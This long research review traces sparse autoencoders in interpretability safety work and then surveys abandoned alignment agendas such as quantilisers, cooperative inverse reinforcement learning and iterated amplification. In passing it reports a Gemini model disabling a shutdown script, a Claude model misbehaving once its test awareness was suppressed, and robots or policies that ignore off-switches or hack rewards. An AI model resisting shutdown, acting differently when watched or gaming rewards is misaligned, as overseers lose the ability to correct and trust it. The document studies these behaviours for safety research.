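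A common measure of reconstruction is the share of loss recovered. Researchers measure how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, and compare that with the damage from deleting the activations. If a model's loss is 2 and deletion raises it to 12, an SAE that raises it to only 2.18 has recovered 98.2% of the loss. Deletion does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction can score high. OpenAI's largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, yet Gao and colleagues calculated that with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

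Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. Such a dictionary would reconstruct every activation perfectly, with only one feature active at a time, but it would not explain anything.

Better reconstruction also didn't reliably bring better features. The gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for similar accuracy, but in blinded ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, their features scored only 0.13 higher on average, a difference that could be chance. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved the proxy measures but made the features harder to interpret, and they never found out why.

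Interpretability scores could also be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation that it responded to every "stop" earned a high automated score. Bricken and colleagues had relied on people reading the features when they compared a trained model with one whose weights were shuffled. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reported that automated scores could miss the difference between trained and random models entirely.

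The sparsity penalty can also produce features with hidden exceptions. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant", but the sparsity penalty is lower if only the second is. The first feature then comes to mean "begins with e, except elephant", a problem that researchers call feature absorption. Such a feature looks correct on almost every example, so someone who used a deception feature as an alarm might not discover its exceptions until the alarm missed a case of deception.

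A safety task would test this directly. For instance, researchers could train a model to lie in certain situations and count how many lies an SAE catches that a linear probe misses. The comparison matters because probes take far fewer resources when people already know what they are looking for. Templeton and colleagues compared the two on a few concepts, building each probe from the same handful of examples they had used to find the feature. They could not interpret the probes, and most of the probes failed to steer the model as intended. This favoured SAEs, but they said they did not yet know whether the advantage would matter in practice. A safety team that cared about a concept would normally collect more than a handful of examples.

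### What the early sceptics expected

The early critics cited in *Scaling Monosemanticity* mostly reported findings, so their forecasts have to be inferred. Robert AIZI found that SAEs recovered only 9 of 180 expected board features in an Othello-playing network. If that was typical, SAEs would often lack the feature a safety team needed. Evan Anders and colleagues found that SAEs trained on toy models learned combinations of concepts as single features. Wes Gurnee called the reconstruction errors "pathological", which suggested that what SAEs left out might be important to the model.

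The most explicit warning about SAEs came from people building them. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected finding them all with current methods to take much more computing power than training the model had, and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

In mid-2024, a careful researcher could have been confident that SAEs found many recognisable concepts in large models, and that changing the corresponding features changed what the models did. Several groups had shown this with their own models and data. The groups were not fully independent, since Anthropic's earlier work on superposition had inspired both of the first projects, but these findings were still better replicated than those of the agendas in earlier sections. The researcher should also have believed that SAEs missed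 a great deal. Reasonable people could have disagreed about whether SAEs would beat simpler methods at a safety task, putting the chance well above or well below one half.

### Good reasons and convenient ones

By then, researchers had enough reason to put substantial effort into SAEs. The method addressed a real obstacle, a rival approach had failed for reasons people understood, and the main worry of 2023, that SAEs would not scale, had partly gone away. SAEs might also turn up concepts that nobody would think to look for, because they don't require researchers to guess the concepts in advance, as probes do. A wrong guess can miss what a network represents. Researchers studying another Othello network, for example, first assumed that it tracked black and white pieces, when it actually tracked the current player's and the opponent's.

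Researchers also had reasons to take up SAEs that had little to do with whether the method would make AI safer. Training SAEs on a large model was expensive, but OpenAI released code and a set of SAEs for GPT-2, and after Gemma Scope a student could study millions of features without training anything. Progress was easy to measure, since a modified SAE that improved reconstruction at a given sparsity was a publishable result. The work also offered mentors and prestige. Cunningham's paper lists MATS among its affiliations, Neel Nanda co-wrote both DeepMind papers, and teams at three leading AI companies had invested heavily in the method.

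Researchers had legitimate reasons to take up SAEs. SAEs gave interpretability something close to a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, including a shared standard for judging results, and good tools make it easier to find out whether an idea works. But the shared standard was a proxy, so a researcher could make steady progress on it for a year without learning whether SAEs helped with anything else.

### The missing negative results

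In early 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues remarked in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks. They knew of two. One study had found SAE features worse than ordinary neurons at separating geographical facts, and another had found them less effective than other methods at making a model forget knowledge about biological weapons. Positive results were also scarce. They listed three, each of which examined a single example, and the quality of the comparisons varied.

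If SAEs had clearly worked on many practical tasks, researchers would have published more successes. So either few had run such tests, or many had run them, failed and not published the results. The first explanation fits the literature better, since so much of it was about improving the proxy measures. But some disappointing results did stay out of formal papers. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team shared replications and negative results that had not met its bar for a paper. One was that an Anthropic technique for reviving dead features worked worse than the older method until the team modified it.

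Negative results also take more work. One good example can show that SAEs are sometimes useful, but arguing that they generally don't help with a task requires testing many versions against strong alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets and five competing methods to test SAEs on probing alone. The amount of work involved would have given a student on a three-month fellowship good reason to choose a different project.

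The published record suggests that the three leading companies working on SAEs mostly had strong evidence that the features were interpretable. A newcomer could reasonably have taken the companies' work as a sign that somebody also had strong evidence that SAEs would help with safety.

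## Did the evidence justify the retreat from sparse autoencoders?

In March 2025, seven months after releasing more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes on a safety task. The team gave SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had put too much effort into it. Researchers had already published three other sets of disappointing results since October 2024, on using SAEs to detect concepts, steer models and remove knowledge from models.

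### DeepMind's experiment

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to reveal something as subtle as deception, they should already make some easier task possible. The team chose to detect prompts in which a user wants help to do harm, because other people cared about this task, success was easy to measure, and SAEs seemed to have a chance of outperforming other methods. A detector has to recognise harmful requests even when they are disguised in ways that were not in its training examples. A linear probe can use every number in a layer's activations, so it may pick up accidental quirks of those examples. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features, each with a recognisable meaning, to work better on new disguises.

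The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench collection and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The team disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, such as asking it to play a character. It also turned some alarming prompts into innocent requests, for example by asking only how many words they contained. The final test used prompts from other collections, two new jailbreaks and new innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capital letters. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples in this final "out-of-distribution" test. The probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models.

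Linear probes were almost perfect, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This means that, given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, they gave the harmful one a higher score 99.9% of the time. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did worse than linear probes on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. The gap was generally small, so the SAE probes were still useful, but linear probes were better and needed much less compute.

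DeepMind had trained the original SAEs on ordinary text rather than real conversations, which may have put them at a disadvantage, but fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost information. When the team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, scores fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAEs.

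SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data for the linear probes that outperformed them. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes.

Smith and colleagues could not say exactly why the SAEs underperformed. The SAEs may have missed important concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. But harmful intent may also be a blend of many concepts, or depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the data, in which case even a perfect SAE might not isolate it in a few features. In hindsight, the team was unsure that an ideal SAE should have done better. This doubt weakens the result more as evidence that SAEs misdescribe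 what is inside a model than as evidence about their usefulness, since safety teams need to detect harmful intent whether or not the model represents it neatly. The team called its results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own".

### Probing, steering and forgetting

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other methods improved results on their 113 datasets. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. In ordinary conditions, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, they did worse than ordinary probes when some training labels were wrong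 or the test data differed from the training data. One feature scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probes read only the last position. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a better way of combining information from the whole prompt, so much of the apparent benefit of SAEs had come from comparing them with a weak alternative.

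The study of steering, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford, 2025), compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2 and 144 labelled examples per concept. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE features, so an SAE supposedly had a feature for each one. In the detection test, a method had to distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it. In the steering test, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 gave 1.5, and a 0 on any criterion gave 0 overall.

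| Method | Detection (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

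Difference in means, one of the simplest such methods, beat SAEs at both tasks. Researchers average a model's activations on texts that contain a concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. To steer the model, they add the result to its activations.

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad descriptions of their features. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked whichever feature best separated the labelled examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is close to the other methods' scores, but it is also about the same as the score from counting words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

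In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove weapons-relevant biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Setting a biology feature to zero did not work, but setting it to negative values made the model fail some of the biology questions, with few side effects in other subjects. Intervening on several features at once removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing technique. They concluded that either the SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve to compete. Five months later, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same task, so the result on unlearning is the most open to dispute.

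### How independent the studies were

The four studies used different tasks, but they were not fully independent because some people worked on more than one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the DeepMind study and the one led by Kantamneni. The lead authors of the Kantamneni study carried it out through MATS, with Nanda as senior author. Arthur Conmy worked on both the DeepMind study and the one on forgetting. Only the Stanford team was separate, though Nanda had advised it on how to choose SAE features. All four teams used Gemma models, and at least three used SAEs from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's collection. A flaw in those SAEs could have affected most of the evidence, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

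Counting two groups is therefore safer than counting four. Smith and colleagues also cited a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAEs at detecting deceptive behaviour. Including that study brings the count closer to three.

The overlap is also reassuring in one way. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda had designed new kinds of SAE and helped build Gemma Scope, so they had good reason to hope that SAEs would do well. If they were biased, it was probably in favour of the method they criticised. Publishing another improvement in reconstruction would have been an easier way to protect their reputations.

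### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They would keep using SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour and finding faults in datasets. They said they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They could imagine returning if they found an especially important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the core problems. In the meantime they planned to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

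Their argument rested on the overall pattern of results, since a single failure might only mean that the task suited SAEs badly. They wrote that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs beat simpler methods. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing a particular kind of code.

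Hardly anyone had looked for such cases before late 2024, so their absence was weak evidence until then. By March 2025 several teams had looked, and at least two of them had picked tasks where they expected SAEs to have an advantage. That justified thinking it much less likely that SAEs would transform interpretability. It gave much less reason to doubt that SAEs were useful for exploration, which was not the main question in any of the four studies. DeepMind's decision was roughly consistent with this reasoning.

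### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team gave up a larger ambition of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. Under the new approach Nanda described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, proxy tasks guide the work from the start, and researchers try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity for a limited time, but then they look for a task that shows whether they have learned anything.

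His leading example came from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the model had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers recorded its activations on a prompt that described a test and on one that described a real user, then subtracted one from the other to get a direction they could use to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. With that awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Removing the direction might have caused some of the misbehaviour if it also carried ideas associated with acting badly, though DeepMind's team thought this unlikely. SAEs did no better than the subtraction, although researchers had hoped for years that they would supply cleaner directions for this purpose.

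The team was frank about its mistakes. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of that year. The team kept improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, without knowing what a better score would allow anyone to do. It made faster progress once it asked what SAEs were good for. It found that SAEs were very good at helping researchers who didn't know what was going on in a model think of new possibilities, but performed worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

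This is a criticism of how the team chose its work as much as of SAEs. The team had spent months on experiments whose results could not have changed anyone's mind about the main question. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the outcome had been foreseeable and blamed a culture of hero worship. Other critics worried about the remedy, arguing that great discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them, so a field that demands quick, measurable progress may rule out the work it most needs. The team conceded that this might be true, but answered that interpretability already had more curiosity-driven research than its value warranted, because so many researchers enjoy it.

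### What researchers found in 2026

Most of the new evidence concerned the measures that SAE researchers had relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, which OpenAI had introduced, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

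Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. If such an SAE scored as well as a normal one, the score could hardly be measuring how much the SAE had discovered. Their headline figures come from a version in which each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

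These SAEs were less random than they sound, because training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so turning it 37 degrees towards the concept would raise their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for editing facts fell from over 0.7 to around 0.6. Detection held up much better, and in one comparison the fixed version matched the normal SAE at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. The results are therefore a serious problem for some standard measures and a milder one for others. The researchers described them as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict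 on SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs, which Chanin had helped to create. Two of SAEBench's measures could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. One of these ranked a perfect SAE, built from the known features of artificial data, below 11 of the 35 he had trained. When he compared four similar designs, he could tell them apart with any confidence on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable measure of usefulness was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

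Unreliable benchmarks could have hidden real improvements in SAEs as easily as they showed false ones. But Chanin's audit does little to undermine the 2025 results against SAEs, because SAEs had done badly on the test that proved most reliable.

The most direct challenge to those results came the same month. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that AxBench had treated SAEs unfairly by relying on poor descriptions of their features. They relabelled the features by matching them with the tags that people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the best matches and used them to steer Gemma 2 9B, which scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

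Their full title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, which is more than the experiment shows. They took the LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who had measured it on a different and often more obscure set of concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because they were easier, so LoRA might have too. The selection process favoured popular topics and features that already had a strong effect on the model's output. Still, the experiment supports the narrower claim that some SAE features steer well, and that anyone who judged SAEs by their automatic descriptions in 2025 underestimated them.

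### Did the field over-invest, and did it then over-correct?

The field almost certainly put too much effort into finding SAE designs that reconstructed activations more accurately. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found no statistically significant improvement in how well their features served as probes. Chanin's audit suggests that researchers could not have reliably measured small improvements. The early work did settle whether SAEs would work on large models at all, so neither finding makes it a mistake. Researchers overinvested later, when they kept improving the scores before checking whether better scores meant more useful SAEs.

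There is little sign that the field over-corrected. Arb Research's count ranked sparse coding second among all agendas in the year to November 2025, which ended eight months after DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its collection of SAEs, later in 2025. Anthropic kept using close relatives of SAEs. Its researchers found that a model was planning ahead by using one such tool, the cross-layer transcoder, and they combined features from such tools with probes and steering to examine new Claude models before release. DeepMind's team expected transcoders to share the weaknesses of SAEs but counted the discovery of planning as a success.

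New papers on SAEs kept appearing in 2026. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), from September, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026), from November, both returned to making models forget. In October, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) presented a design in *Shaped SAEs* that beat earlier SAEs on SAEBench, but the gains were marginal on the 113-dataset test, which Chanin had found more trustworthy. They wrote that newer SAEs had answered Kantamneni and colleagues' objections, but they focused mainly on probes limited to a few features, and a company that wants to catch harmful requests has no reason to accept that limit.

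These papers show that researchers can still do and publish SAE work, and that some of that work now examines whether scores mean anything rather than trying to improve them, but there are too few papers to show whether the total amount of SAE research has fallen. The retreat was mostly one team's, along with a loss of confidence among people who had hoped SAEs would change everything.

### The case for updating

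DeepMind's decision is the clearest example so far of researchers changing course because of evidence. The team designed an experiment to find out whether SAEs were worth more of its time, made a prediction, and announced the change after the prediction failed. The other three studies had also come out by then. People's entry into the field looks less evidence-driven, since many had joined before anyone had tested SAEs on a practical task.

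The team gave specific reasons for retreating from SAEs, but its condition for returning, "significant progress" on their core problems, could mean almost anything. It could have set a better one by promising to look again if an SAE probe matched a linear probe on the team's own set of 3,850 unfamiliar prompts. Without such a threshold, nobody can say whether the steering results of May 2026 should have brought anyone back.

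Researchers who kept working on SAEs have not suffered much for it. Smith and colleagues listed the SAE projects they still wanted others to pursue, and praised a recent design that reduced feature absorption. Chanin did his audit with support from MATS. Others work outside the alignment field, at universities in Denmark and California, where a decision by a team at Google has less influence on what they can study.

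### Do the replacements face the same baselines?

The evidence supports using linear probes for detection. They beat SAEs in DeepMind's experiment and in most of the comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues, who had made a real effort to help the SAEs. But DeepMind's task, on which the score was 0.999, was too easy to distinguish a good probe from an excellent one. On Wu and colleagues' harder mixture of concepts, linear probes scored 0.940, only slightly better than asking a language model (0.929) or counting words (0.914), neither of which uses the model's activations. Probes may still be worth using because they take so little compute to run.

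Steering vectors also did much worse than prompting on AxBench, the benchmark that critics of SAEs often cite. Difference in means scored 0.239 and SAEs scored 0.165, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Anyone who abandons SAEs because prompting beats them ought to abandon most steering vectors for the same reason. Anthropic used a steering-vector technique on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The best defence of steering is that prompting cannot do every job. Telling a model to ignore the possibility of a test, for example, might make it more suspicious, and DeepMind's team could not think of any method likely to do better than steering in that case. Prompting is therefore not a fair baseline for either SAEs or steering vectors in some uses. It is fairer there to compare the two with each other, and steering vectors have usually done better, by modest margins.

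DeepMind's team has at least made the hard comparison part of its method by telling researchers to try prompting before anything more elaborate. It followed this advice when investigating an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about which of two instructions took priority. It changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else. The model then complied every time, so the team did not need to examine its activations.

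## What happens to agendas that are dropped without being refuted?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly explained why it cut back on sparse autoencoders. Most alignment agendas end without such an explanation. People stop writing about them, and someone who enters the field three years later has trouble telling whether an idea failed, became standard practice or lost its main author.

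### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists judge theories in two ways. They accept a theory when the evidence justifies treating it as true, and they pursue one when they think it deserves more work. The two judgements often differ. Whitt (2023), in *Theory Pursuit*, describes nineteenth-century chemists who pursued John Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it.

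Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, treat pursuit as an investment, in which a researcher weighs what she expects to learn against the resources the work will require. Suppose one agenda has a 10% chance of producing a result worth 100 units and needs five years of work, for an expected return of 2 units a year. A rival with a 30% chance of an equally good result for the same effort has an expected return of 6. Moving to the rival is sensible even though nobody has learned anything bad about the old agenda. But if the rival's chance later falls to 5%, the old agenda is the better choice again, and people will need to know what state it was in when they left.

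Some projects are very informative whether they succeed or fail. Duerr and Fischer's example is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where ruling the particle out would have been as informative as finding it. Few alignment agendas are like this. If five people look for a safe training method for three years and don't find one, they have learned only a little about how hard it is to find one.

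Laudan suggested pursuing whichever research tradition solves problems fastest. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) criticised this rule with cognitive science in mind. In alignment, the rule would favour work that yields quick results over work on hard theoretical problems, which show almost no progress until somebody solves them.

Imre Lakatos judged a whole line of research by how it develops over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that a research programme has a hard core of claims that its members protect, surrounded by assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if its members only explain failures away. Even a degenerating programme can recover, and Lakatos thought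 that scientists could reasonably stay with a programme for a long time despite contrary evidence. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the earth moves, but nobody could detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published.

An agenda that people abandon without refuting is neither progressive nor degenerating, because nobody develops the next version that would succeed or fail. If they also don't record why they left, newcomers may repeat attempts that have already failed, or assume the agenda was refuted and never look into it.

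### Which ideas have people abandoned?

Someone on LessWrong asked which alignment ideas the field had more or less abandoned, and suggested six, including impact measures, quantilisers and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Respondents disagreed about several of them. The list also included microscope AI, the proposal to learn from the knowledge a network contains without letting the network act. One respondent expected most people to return to it once a training run looked really dangerous, and another thought that language models writing code and formal proofs were already a version of it. A third said that one method related to debate was no more abandoned than debate itself, since none of these methods had been easy to make work.

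Their disagreement was partly about what counts as an exit. There are at least five kinds, and each leaves later researchers with a different question.

| Kind of exit | Example | What a later researcher needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed into practice | Quantilisers | Which safety properties survived |
| Renamed | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Whether the old objections still apply |
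| Main author moved on | Iterated amplification | Why, and whether anyone else could continue |
| Found too hard | Debate | Exactly where it got stuck |
| Made irrelevant by how AI was built | Impact measures | Which assumption about AI changed |

### Quantilisers and the KL penalty

An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market might crash the market. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed in 2015 that an AI should choose at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one. Her design, called a quantiliser, starts from a base distribution γ, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks among those in proportion to γ, so each action a that it keeps has probability γ(a)/q, apart from ties at the cutoff.

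A quantiliser therefore makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. If a person would do something disastrous one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will do it at most one time in ten thousand. Expected harm also rises by at most a factor of 1/q, as MIRI explained when it announced the paper. Taylor also proved that if all you know about the harm is that it is low on average under γ, no other strategy gets more utility for the same worst-case guarantee.

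The quantiliser's safety guarantee depends on how safe γ, the trusted distribution, is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple from a big heap containing one rotten apple, then asks where a trusted distribution would come from. MIRI also admitted that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. *When to use quantilization* adds that an AI acting freely in the world could do astronomical good or harm, which breaks the assumptions behind the guarantee.

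Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisation on three simple games in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, the aim was to hop along but the reward was for leaning forward, and a program that maximised the reward fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three games. However, they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

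Few people work on quantilisers by name today, but a similar idea is common in the training of language models. In RLHF, developers usually maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. The model can pursue reward, but pays for behaving in ways that the earlier model would have found unlikely. One respondent in the LessWrong discussion called this a more elegant version of quantilisation, and said that the field had adopted it by accident because models produced mush without it. The accident is probably overstated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty as the risk that a model will exploit errors in the learned reward, which was close to Taylor's concern.

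The penalty gives a weaker guarantee, however, because KL divergence is an average. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) from its base distribution. With the same KL divergence, a model that otherwise behaved as before could take the one-in-a-million action about 38% of the time, whereas the quantiliser could take it at most 0.01% of the time.

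Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare, a model can earn an enormous average reward by occasionally producing them. Its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero, and it is no more useful than before training. They proved a similar result for an agent that picks at random among actions above a very high reward threshold, so a quantiliser with a tiny q has much the same weakness. The reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, so these results are more a warning about future systems than an explanation of current failures.

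*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, and proves that this prevents unlimited inflation of the reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. KL is one member of the family of Rényi divergences. The member at the far end of the family depends only on the largest increase in any action's probability, which is exactly what a quantiliser limits. The new penalty is therefore a partial return to Taylor's proposal.

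Practice has been moving in the other direction. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, drops the KL term on the grounds that such models can move far from where they started, which makes the restriction unnecessary. It addresses reward hacking separately, by replacing the learned reward with a rule that checks the final answer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the term but periodically replaces π₀ with a recent copy of the model. If an action can become a hundred times as likely in each stage between replacements, it can become a million times as likely after three stages, so the original limit no longer restricts the model much.

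Robotics researchers still test an idea close to quantilisation. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that sampling many candidate actions and choosing randomly among the high-scoring ones gives modest protection against misleading scores. Pre-trained models now provide a practical source for γ, the base distribution, but nobody has shown that what they would ordinarily do is safe.

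### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley proposed that a robot should not have a fixed objective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot play a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The robot has to learn what she wants from her actions, and she has a reason to teach it.

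A follow-up paper by the same group used this to explain why a robot might let someone switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and lets the person decide, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot defers to her because it is uncertain what she wants and she isn't.

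The robot may stop deferring once it is certain what an action is worth. If it is certain that the action is worth 10 but thinks that she presses the switch by mistake 10% of the time, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so it ignores her. That is fine if the robot is right, but Ryan Carey, who later ran the quantiliser experiments, pointed out that designers may give it a wrong set of possible objectives or a wrong model of the person. It can then become certain of something false and stop deferring just when people need it to defer.

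Research on CIRL continues under the name "assistance games", which Russell's group now prefers. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft without being told what they wanted to build. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and the assistant reduced the number of actions people had to take. This answers the objection that assistance games were too hard to compute at any useful scale, but Carey's objection still stands. A respondent in the LessWrong discussion thought three compatible things about CIRL: that it was basically the right idea, that it was hard to protect against this kind of error, and that it had been largely abandoned.

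### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano's iterated amplification was a plan for supervising an AI on questions too hard for any person. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the AI to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the improved AI. If each step preserves the person's intentions, the AI should become more capable while still doing what the person wants.

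Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried this in 2018 on five toy problems. In one, the AI had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. The simulated expert could only split the question. To find the position after 40 shuffles, for instance, it would ask for the position after 20, then ask where an item starting there would be after another 20. The AI learned to answer the long questions without seeing correct answers to them, and at worst somewhat more slowly than an AI that did see them.

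Questions about shuffles split neatly into parts, but it is much less clear that questions like "is this company's plan wise?" do. Small errors in the parts may also add up. A more basic question is why the result should be safe. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* cites Yudkowsky's view that the core idea is to imitate human behaviour reliably, since many disasters would involve an AI acting in ways no human would. According to the post, this is less compelling than it once seemed, because the distinction between imitating people and pursuing reward has turned out to be unclear.

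Christiano's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge implied a further objection to amplification. If training outpaces any process people can follow, an amplified human might never catch up with the AI she supervises. By the time *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* appeared, Christiano was working on heuristic arguments. He had given a reason for the change, but a newcomer would have to find it in a report about another problem.

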